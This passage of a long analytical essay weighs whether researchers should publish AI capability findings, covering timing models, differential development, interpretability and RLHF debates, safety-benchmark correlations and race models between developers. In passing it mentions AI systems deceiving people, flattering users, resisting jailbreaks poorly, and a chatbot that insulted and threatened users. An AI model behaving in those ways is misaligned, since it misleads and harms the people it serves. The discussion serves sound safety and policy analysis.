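One of Bostrom's inputs makes delay look more harmful than it is. He gets the death rate before launch by dividing one by 40 years, which gives 2.5 percent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of humanity a year. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, while a constant 2.5 percent has them dying at the same rate from the start. For delays of a few years, the lower rate is the right one. In the simplest version of the model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the lower rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. Accounting for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages makes the wait slightly shorter.

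The correction matters less with the 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, because impatience then accounts for much of the result. In that case, Bostrom finds it best to launch immediately if aversion to gambling is left out. With the lower death rate, it is best to wait nearly two and a half years. His conclusion that very long delays are seldom worthwhile for people now alive mostly holds up, but the case for launching at once is much weaker than it appears from his tables.

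The choice of death rate changes how bad the alignment lag must be before it makes sense for the researcher to withhold her finding. At a 20 percent risk, a year of delay must remove about 1.9 points of risk to be worthwhile under Bostrom's death rate, but only about 0.5 under the actual rate. Her example of two points per year is barely above the first threshold and well above the second.

### Jones on growth and extinction

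In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, with economic growth as the main benefit. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. When the planner stops, the risk ends and people keep the wealth they have gained.

In a simple version where growth stops with the AI, the planner should continue as long as

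g > δ × v(c),

where g is the yearly growth that AI brings, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption at level c. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives while being alive to enjoy what they have is worth more. At some point the growth no longer justifies the risk.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's income halves the value of another dollar to them. When γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Jones's first model used logarithmic utility, according to Markus' Academy (2025), which hosted a lecture by him. Suppose AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

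| γ | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Highest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | No limit below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2.4% | 8% |

Growth and danger are the same in every row, but the best total risk ranges from 2 to 33 percent. At a γ of 2 or more, extra money soon does little to improve people's lives, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a large chance of death. A person in a rich country who thinks AI's main benefit will be cheaper goods and services should therefore accept very little extinction risk for it.

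People could accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra cars do, at least while lives are short, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. If AI doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80, people could accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 50 percent even if AI added nothing to consumption. Bostrom similarly summarises Jones's results as showing that the best time to run AI is highly sensitive to how fast extra consumption loses value, and that including AI's effect on mortality greatly increases the risk worth taking. Much of the disagreement about the benefits of early AI is therefore about whether it would mainly make people richer or mainly keep them alive.

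Jones's planner can only continue or stop AI development, whereas a publisher can only speed it up or slow it down. If a finding raises growth g and the yearly risk δ in the same proportion, it doesn't change whether g is greater than δ × v(c). Such a finding does good if continuing was already the right choice and harm if it wasn't.

The planner also gains nothing by waiting, because the yearly risk is constant. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for safety progress and for growth that doesn't come from AI. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind his results on pauses had mistakenly returned choices that were only locally best. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

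### Whose lives count

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his calculation. He notes that his 2003 work implies that, for someone who counts all future people, even very long delays can be right if they lower existential risk. He had also written in his earlier paper on openness that judgements about its long-term effects may depend on whether the aim is to benefit only the present generation or future ones as well.

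By Carlsmith's figures, whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends heavily on how much weight future people get. A year's delay leads to the deaths of about 0.75 percent of people now alive and adds about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk unrelated to AI. If only living people count, the delay is worthwhile when it removes about 0.85 points of risk from AI. The threshold falls to about 0.5 points if humanity's future matters as much as everyone now alive put together, and to 0.1 points if the future outweighs the present completely. A publisher who believes that each year of speed-up adds 0.3 points of risk should therefore publish her method if she cares only about people now alive, and withhold it if she gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

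Faster progress may be better even when future people are counted. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity can build doomsday technologies but is still too poor to spend much on preventing them. Faster growth shortens this dangerous period, so it can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the risk in the near term.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine one part at a time. Another participant defended the assumption, arguing that most people do care mainly about people now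 alive, and cited falling birth rates and a survey whose participants, when asked directly, didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The critic answered that almost any elected politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life.

Both can be right about how people behave. Politicians spend far more on today's voters than on their distant descendants, but few would be indifferent to extinction. A moderate concern for the future can change a publisher's decision, because giving the future the same total weight as all the people now alive nearly halves the reduction in risk needed to justify delay.

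Speed also matters more to some people alive today than to others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble, and the old and sick have less time to wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours speed. The people who decide whether to publish AI papers tend to be young, healthy and well paid, so by his argument they can wait longer than most of the people their decisions affect. Bostrom rejects the view that people who have reached 70 have already had a full life and can't lose much by missing superintelligence. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

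### Benefits that don't need more powerful AI

The cost of delay is only the loss of benefits that need more powerful AI. Researchers can keep applying systems like AlphaFold 2, which is far from a general intelligence, to medicine however slowly frontier AI advances. Deaths that existing models help prevent are therefore not part of that cost.

Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before anyone launches superintelligence. This lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if capable systems already exist, the risk starts at 50 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause is about 15 years. He thinks such an early breakthrough is more plausible if general AI is still decades away, but gives no probability for it. Anyone who thinks specialised models could do most of the medical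 work has good reason to accept much longer delays than his main results suggest.

Bostrom expects that systems just short of general intelligence won't reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If these delays come partly from a shortage of hospitals or trial volunteers, that shortage would slow a superintelligence too, and its early arrival would save fewer lives than the 170,000-a-day figure implies.

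### Publishing before and after capable systems exist

Bostrom divides the future into a phase before developers can build general AI and a phase in which they could launch it but haven't yet. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly through the first phase and more slowly through the second. In the first phase, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have the real system, he expects safety research to progress quickly at first, then more slowly after they solve the easier problems.

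In one scenario, general AI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until it arrives. Once capable systems exist, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent and a planner could skip the five years, the best choice would be to skip them, pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best choice is to wait the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

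So whether publishing a capability finding does harm may depend on when it comes out. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss publication, but in his first phase, publishing a method that brings general AI forward would usually be beneficial, unless the risk is very high. During the pause, the same kind of paper could do serious harm. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and safety work is cutting it by 70 percent a year. A paper that helps a competitor catch up, and so shortens the leader's pause by four days, would add about 0.13 percentage points of risk. About 0.008 percent of humanity would die in those four days, so the added risk is roughly sixteen times as large.

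A researcher can't publish a paper in the first phase and withdraw it in the second. This matters less for a one-off saving of compute, which leaves the length of the pause roughly unchanged. It matters more if only the leader had the method, because publishing it then gives away part of the lead that would make a pause possible, and that lead is already only a few months long.

It is also hard to say when the second phase starts. Bostrom wrote in February 2026 that nobody could yet launch full general AI, but by September Amodei was asking developers to slow down. A strong accelerationist doesn't need to know when it starts, because they count speed as a reason to publish at every stage. By the same reasoning, frontier developers who keep their training methods secret for commercial advantage are letting people die, which is hard to accept for an accelerationist who runs such a company.

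Readers have already simplified Bostrom's argument into general support for acceleration. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a slowdown might make sense at the very end. A critic had predicted that people would quote the paper this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. In the paper, Bostrom says he is not advocating any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including military secrecy, cheating on treaties, and a ban that never ends. Few of these apply to a researcher who keeps one method to herself. The main ones that do are that somebody less careful may develop the method anyway, and that unused methods may pile up into an overhang.

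## Whether it depends on which technologies are sped up

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than their overall speed, though the arguments about alignment and about the benefits of early AI mostly treat progress as one quantity that a publisher can speed up or slow down. Suppose a dangerous technology is due in three years and the protection against it in four, leaving the world exposed for a year. A finding that brings both forward by six months doesn't change the length of the exposure. If it brings forward only the protection, the exposure falls to six months, and if it brings forward only the danger, the exposure grows to eighteen months.

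Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the speed of everything. Under this approach, someone deciding whether to publish a finding asks which technologies it would speed up, rather than whether faster progress is worse in general.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin presented a popular version of the idea in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin argued that delaying technology does great harm, but also that AI is different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that Buterin combines ideas people often think are in tension, rather than simply telling people to stop or go faster.

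Buterin developed the position in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He favours tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, and that keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. He focuses mainly on physical, biological, cyber and information defence. In one of his scenarios, set in 2042, a software update lets pocket air testers detect a new virus, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. The virus dies out because buildings already filter their air and about 60 percent of people wear masks when the testers beep.

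Each part of the name stands for a safeguard against a different failure. Acceleration without defence leaves the world open to catastrophe, or to someone who takes permanent power by promising protection. Defence under central control fails if whoever controls it is the danger. People who try to defend themselves by slowing technology lose its benefits, while anyone who cheats gets ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety, was that his programme would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that with perhaps three years until general AI and three more until superintelligence, speeding up good technologies isn't enough. He accepted that he had offered no specific way to slow bad technologies. He now supports making the users of AI liable for damage it does, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would push them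 to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, because he thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Defensive acceleration is therefore more useful for deciding what to build than what to withhold. The researcher's compute-saving method would help a team building a more dangerous general model as much as a team writing software for air testers. It would also let smaller companies train stronger models, which serves d/acc's aim of decentralisation but not its aim of defence. Buterin complains that many enthusiasts for decentralised AI neglect defence, so he would probably not count her method as d/acc.

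### The ratio test

For most AI findings, the protective technology in question is alignment. Earlier, the added risk from a publication was f(0) × (d − a), where d is how far it brings dangerous AI forward and a is how far it brings alignment forward. A general finding helps alignment only because alignment researchers get better AI to study and use. A safety finding also helps directly. If h is the direct help, and k is the part of a day that alignment gains from each day of general progress, then

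a = h + k × d.

In an earlier example, with 3 points of risk for each year of speed-up, publishing did harm if alignment gained less than three quarters of a day for each day that danger moved forward. If k is one third, h must be at least five twelfths to reach that threshold. A finding that brings dangerous AI forward by a day is then worth publishing if it directly brings alignment forward by at least ten hours. The compute-saving method gives alignment no direct help, so on these numbers publishing it does harm.

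Applying the test to a real paper means guessing d and h. Even people who share the aim of making AI safe can make very different guesses, as they have for interpretability research and training from human feedback.

### Interpretability and the hungry hippos

One goal of interpretability research is to tell whether a model is deceiving people. In 2022, Anthropic published research on induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This research was basic science about how existing models work.

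That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced H3, an architecture that replaces nearly all of a Transformer's attention with state-space layers. These layers carry a running summary of the text, much as recurrent networks do, but can process a long text in parallel. Making a text ten times as long multiplies the computation by a hundred for attention but by only a little more than ten for H3.

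According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, the H3 researchers found that earlier state-space layers were bad at two things language modelling depends on: recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with each other. They therefore stacked two layers, one with a short window on recent tokens and one that carries information across the whole text, and multiplied their outputs together. To explain what the new design had to do, they sketched how a two-layer attention network solves a recall task, in which it sees pairs of items and must later supply the partner of one of them. They credited Anthropic's work on induction heads with inspiring the sketch. They also proved that a toy version of H3 could solve the task. The developers of Hyena, a successor to H3, thanked interpretability researchers too.

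In 2023, an alignment researcher presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. The researcher thought that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI forward by much, but that H3 made the downsides of publishing interpretability research more serious. Others replied that many earlier papers had also credited interpretability, and that as far as they knew, none of the resulting improvements had lasted as models grew.

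According to the survey, H3 closed most of the gap between state-space layers and attention in language modelling, and its fast code for modern chips was a direct ancestor of the code in later models. But H3 applied the same fixed rule to every token, a limitation that the better-known Mamba architecture later removed.

As an invented example, suppose this line of work has a one in ten chance of eventually doubling the efficiency of frontier training, which would speed up progress by about 93 days, and that the research on induction heads deserves a tenth of the credit. The expected speed-up from that research is then less than a day, even before discounting for the chance that others would have found the same thing. A useful step towards detecting deception could easily outweigh that.

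Defenders of interpretability research have their own reason to claim that it has a larger effect on AI progress. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that the field is useless by listing improvements it led to, including H3, a related architecture called BASED, and an image classifier from 2013 that was the best of its time. If these examples are right, they are also evidence that interpretability research speeds up AI.

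### Who should see interpretability findings

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who work on alignment, proposed a rule close to the ratio test. They would decide whether to publish a finding by comparing how easily it advances alignment with how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They described three ways a finding might advance capabilities. It might contain a better method, give somebody an idea for one, as happened with H3, or provide tools that let developers improve models faster.

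Under this rule, publishing another example of a known mechanism inside a model is nearly harmless, and so is publishing a technique for detecting whether a model represents some concept. A basic insight into how neural networks store information deserves more caution because it could change how people design them. They would show such a finding to a small trusted group first and publish ordinary work widely. They pointed out that a few findings account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published several minor results without harm has learned little about whether the next one is safe.

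Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think people should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He would like researchers from several organisations to form a network, share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance frontier AI capabilities. He acknowledges that open publication could both make powerful AI arrive sooner and improve the odds that it goes well, but suspects that in practice it doesn't do both. He also thinks it is much more important to keep direct capabilities research private, so his view gives a stronger reason to withhold the compute-saving method than any interpretability paper.

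Sceptics of these worries think interpretability has contributed almost nothing to capabilities, because developers mostly improve models through broad ideas and trial and error, and researchers who aren't trying to get more out of training rarely do so by accident. One prominent interpretability researcher worries more about secrecy and paralysis, particularly among beginners who think their first project might be dangerous. He would still ask whether a finding directly helps capability researchers without helping anyone understand models better.

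The strongest reply to the sceptics is that interpretability has had little effect on capabilities because it doesn't work well yet. One researcher thinks alignment will require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expects that anyone who could do that could also build far better models. He compares AI to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. If he is right, interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far is weak evidence that its effect will stay small.

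If a better tool brings both alignment and dangerous AI forward ten times as far as a weaker one, the ratio between them stays the same, and the net effect is ten times as large in the same direction. So a tool being more powerful isn't enough to make publishing wrong. Showing that the ratio shifts would take a separate argument, such as evidence that capability researchers learn to exploit deep insights faster than alignment researchers do.

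The sizes of the two fields matter, but their effect depends on how a finding saves work. Suppose 500 people work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities. If a finding saves each field ten years of one person's work, alignment moves forward by about a week and capabilities by about four hours, so publishing clearly helps. But if the finding saves every reader a week of work, both fields move forward by a week. Sceptics tend to have the first case in mind, and Soares's supporters the second. Which case is more realistic depends on whether a paper solves one problem that everybody shares or helps each reader with a different problem.

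Openness can also raise h. One participant in this debate compared interpretability to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. If safety depends on good tools in everyday use, secrecy does far more harm than it would if one brilliant insight were enough. He would rather have capabilities six months further ahead, with developers who can easily look inside their models and do, than have the extra six months without the tools. In terms of the test, he thinks the tools are worth more than six months of alignment work.

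### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case than interpretability because it became part of a hugely popular product. Paul Christiano began writing about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His basic plan for alignment was for humans, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model to take the actions they approve of. He expected this to run into trouble when models did things people couldn't evaluate, and he wanted to find out how. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even a simple form of training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

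Looking back in 2023, Christiano defended this work. Several more ambitious proposals rely on the same machinery, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He argued that researchers learn more about how such methods fail by building them than by speculating, and that people outside the field ignore warnings about methods nobody has tried. He "wildly" guessed that all his work at OpenAI on human feedback and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

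His main critic thought the speedup was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT brought general AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. That makes 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF, before any reduction for the possibility that someone else would have developed it anyway. On the numbers used above, the speedup of a few days that Christiano estimated would be justified if RLHF directly advanced alignment by about two days. The critic's estimate would require 12 to 23 days.

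Much of the disagreement is about what made ChatGPT usable. The critic said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained the model to hold a conversation and made it easy to access, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought OpenAI could have had very similar success by training the model to imitate good dialogues instead.

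Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, insulted and threatened users. The critic took it as an example of what happens without RLHF, based on another writer's guess about its training. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the example settles very little.

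Christiano concedes that most of the methods he hoped would follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with larger models. He had expected them to work with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. Researchers could therefore have waited until somebody developed RLHF for commercial reasons and done other alignment work in the meantime. This affects the other side of the ratio by lowering h for the early work, though how much depends on how useful the other work would have been.

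He still rejected the idea of slowing AI by refusing to make it do what people want. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist them. A useless product delays investment, but alignment researchers need models that follow instructions. Developers who underestimate their models may also scale them up more suddenly later.

RLHF is hard to classify because a model that better understands and does what its user wants is both more aligned, in an everyday sense, and more useful. Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He said RLHF research needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that knows the right answer but gives a different one.

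### Attempts to measure the ratio

Measuring safety and capability together is a natural way to replace such arguments with evidence. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) credit two of their own team, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, with the goal of making AI safer than the usual growth in capability would make it. But they say the pair's earlier work contained little measurement, and they set out to supply more.

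They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using the direction in which the models differed most. That score captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

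| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Knowing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowing how sure to be | Calibration error on MMLU | 20.1% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
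| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. For comparison, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5 percent. A company can therefore raise many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model, and Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The MT-Bench result supports Christiano's warning about RLHF, because a method that makes answers more pleasing may mainly be making the model more capable. The negative correlations suggest that a general capability finding tends to increase flattery and dangerous knowledge unless somebody works against them.

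The correlations are still a poor way to judge a single paper, because they compare different models and a publisher needs to know what her method does to one model. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are, has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across models, but it can be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. A method can make a model safer without making it more capable, even if scores on the safety test usually correlate with capability.

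A publisher could therefore train the same model with and without her method, record the capability and safety scores, and subtract the safety gain that ordinary progress would have brought for the same gain in capability. Suppose the method improves capability by as much as a month of ordinary progress and raises a safety score by 6 points. If ordinary progress raises that score by 2 points a month, the method adds 4 points beyond ordinary progress. If ordinary progress lowers the score by 2 points a month, as it might for resistance to jailbreaks, the method adds 8 points. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often drop this sort of control when a test becomes popular, and they recommend designing safety tests that don't track capability.

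The remaining problem is that nobody knows how many points on a jailbreak test equal a month of progress towards adequate alignment, so the measurement gives a trustworthy value for d but a much weaker one for h. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established tests. The strongest models they tested, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind today's, and the researchers expected the relationship between safety and capability to change as models improved. So the ratio for the two cases above is still a matter of judgement.

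### When anyone can call their work defensive

It is easy to label work as defensive or as safety research. Buterin notes that some people call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Ren and colleagues describe how ordinary capability research can come to count as safety research because a safety team wrote it, because a company wants to look responsible, or because a grantmaker pays for safety. They say some of this work would look like a standard capabilities paper if only the author list were changed.

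This is a good reason to ignore the label "defensive" and ask for the estimates behind it. A publisher who calls her method defensive should be able to name the failure it prevents, say who would use it for that purpose, and show how it affects a model's general ability. If a capabilities team would adopt the method immediately and a safety team would have no particular use for it, calling it defensive adds nothing.

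The more serious objection is that general-purpose AI helps both defence and offence. A model that finds holes in software helps owners fix them and attackers exploit them, and who gains more depends on who acts first. Differential development works best for narrow technologies such as air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons. The closer a finding comes to improving intelligence in general, the less control its publisher has over which technologies it speeds up.

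The compute-saving method would help alignment researchers outside the big companies, who have little compute, run more experiments. But capability researchers would save the same fifth, and so would every developer on its next large training run. It's therefore fairly clear that the researcher would need a different argument to justify publishing, such as that early AI would be beneficial or that the speed-up is small.

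Safety researchers can do more to change the ratio. One critic of open-ended interpretability research recommends studying the parts of a model that matter most for alignment, such as how it represents its goals, and reporting only the results relevant to them. This approach might have excluded the research on induction heads, which set out to explain Transformers in general. It might also exclude the discovery that matters most for alignment, since nobody has yet shown which parts of a model are most important to study.

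## Who is sped up: races between companies and between states

How dangerous a finding is can also depend on which developers use it. Suppose a leading developer will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and its closest rival in 31, and the compute-saving method would get any developer that uses it there one month sooner.

| Who uses the method | Leader arrives in | Rival arrives in | Leader's margin |
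|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Everyone | 23 months | 30 months | 7 months |
| Only the leader | 23 months | 31 months | 8 months |
| Only the rival | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |

The average speed-up is half a month whether only the leader or only the rival has the method, but the leader's margin is two months longer when the leader has it. Publishing gives the method to everyone. If nobody was using it before, the margin stays at seven months. If the leader was already using it in secret, publishing shortens the leader's margin by a month without changing when the first dangerous system arrives.

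### Openness and the room to pause

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness treats the effect on the race as more important than the effect on speed. Bostrom expected that if everybody had the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front when somebody builds the first superintelligence.

A leader with a small margin may be unable to pause. Bostrom supposes that some safety work can only begin once the system is complete, and that it takes six months. The leader in the example could do this work and still be ahead. But if its rival alone got two more methods that each saved a month, the leader's margin would shrink to five months, and it would have to choose between finishing the work and staying ahead. A small margin also makes it harder to use safety measures that weaken the system. If a safe AI ran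 a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer could use the safe one and stay ahead only if nobody else was close. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness, which makes it harder for a small group to seize control of the future and lets outsiders look for dangers. He suspected that outsiders would help safety more than performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about how well it works. He was less hopeful that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, since developers who share code may also share its flaws.

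His verdict therefore depends on what a developer shares. Sharing safety methods seems clearly good to him, as long as it doesn't reveal much else. Openness about goals and governance is also generally good, because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. Openness about systems' capabilities helps governments prepare but may intensify the race. He worries most about openness in science and code, which would include sharing the compute-saving method.

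Since methods eventually spread anyway, a developer could share its work while advanced AI is far off and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer who can stop sharing at any time hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. The advice to share early and stop later was easier to apply in 2017 than in late 2026, when Amodei was warning of catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

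### Why close rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) turned the worry about close races into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

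A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e) × s. The follower stays behind only if

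(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If a publication halves the gap, the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity also halves, the chance returns to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

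| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every case. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones feel fairly secure. When everyone knows everything, strong teams also cut corners if a rival is close behind, and adding teams raises the risk. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent.

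Publishing a training method changes the gap between developers in this race, while publishing a benchmark score or announcing a forthcoming model shows rivals how large the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information concerns knowledge of the gap. They argue against sharing a method on the simpler ground that small gaps are dangerous.

### When winning depends partly on luck

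Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

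where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in which the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In less decisive races, luck matters more and states gain less by cutting corners, and the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm of discovering a small one. States that know only their own capabilities can't tell when one of them has almost no chance of winning, so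 they keep taking risks.

This table works out the model for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster if luck matters (m = 4) | Chance of disaster if the highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% |

Learning that a rival is equally capable makes disaster certain if the race is perfectly decisive, but gives it a 50% chance if the race is less decisive (m = 4). A state that is far ahead stays fairly safe in both cases. Narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.5 raises the danger in both. A less decisive race therefore makes it safer for developers to reveal how capable they are, but not to hand a method to the follower.

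Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. A preliminary version of the paper, Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a simulation in which public knowledge becomes the more dangerous kind only when the decisiveness, m, is above about 6, but that result is for one choice of enmity and range of capabilities. They suggest that the race is less decisive if researchers don't know which algorithms will lead to powerful AI, and more decisive if developers can build it by adding compute to known algorithms. The scaling laws are evidence that the race is quite decisive.

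Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state relies on the other's caution. A method that helps a careless follower can therefore do harm even if the follower never takes the lead.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The best-studied gap is the one between American and Chinese companies. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap may be shrinking. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models now match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

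In December 2026, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The writer added that the American lead is probably about two months longer than release dates suggest, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

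The estimate of how far behind Chinese companies would otherwise be relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The formula used earlier for the value of a finding gives nearly the same lead, ln 16 / ln 15, or just over a year. The institute estimates that distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, reduces this lead by about 6.5 months.

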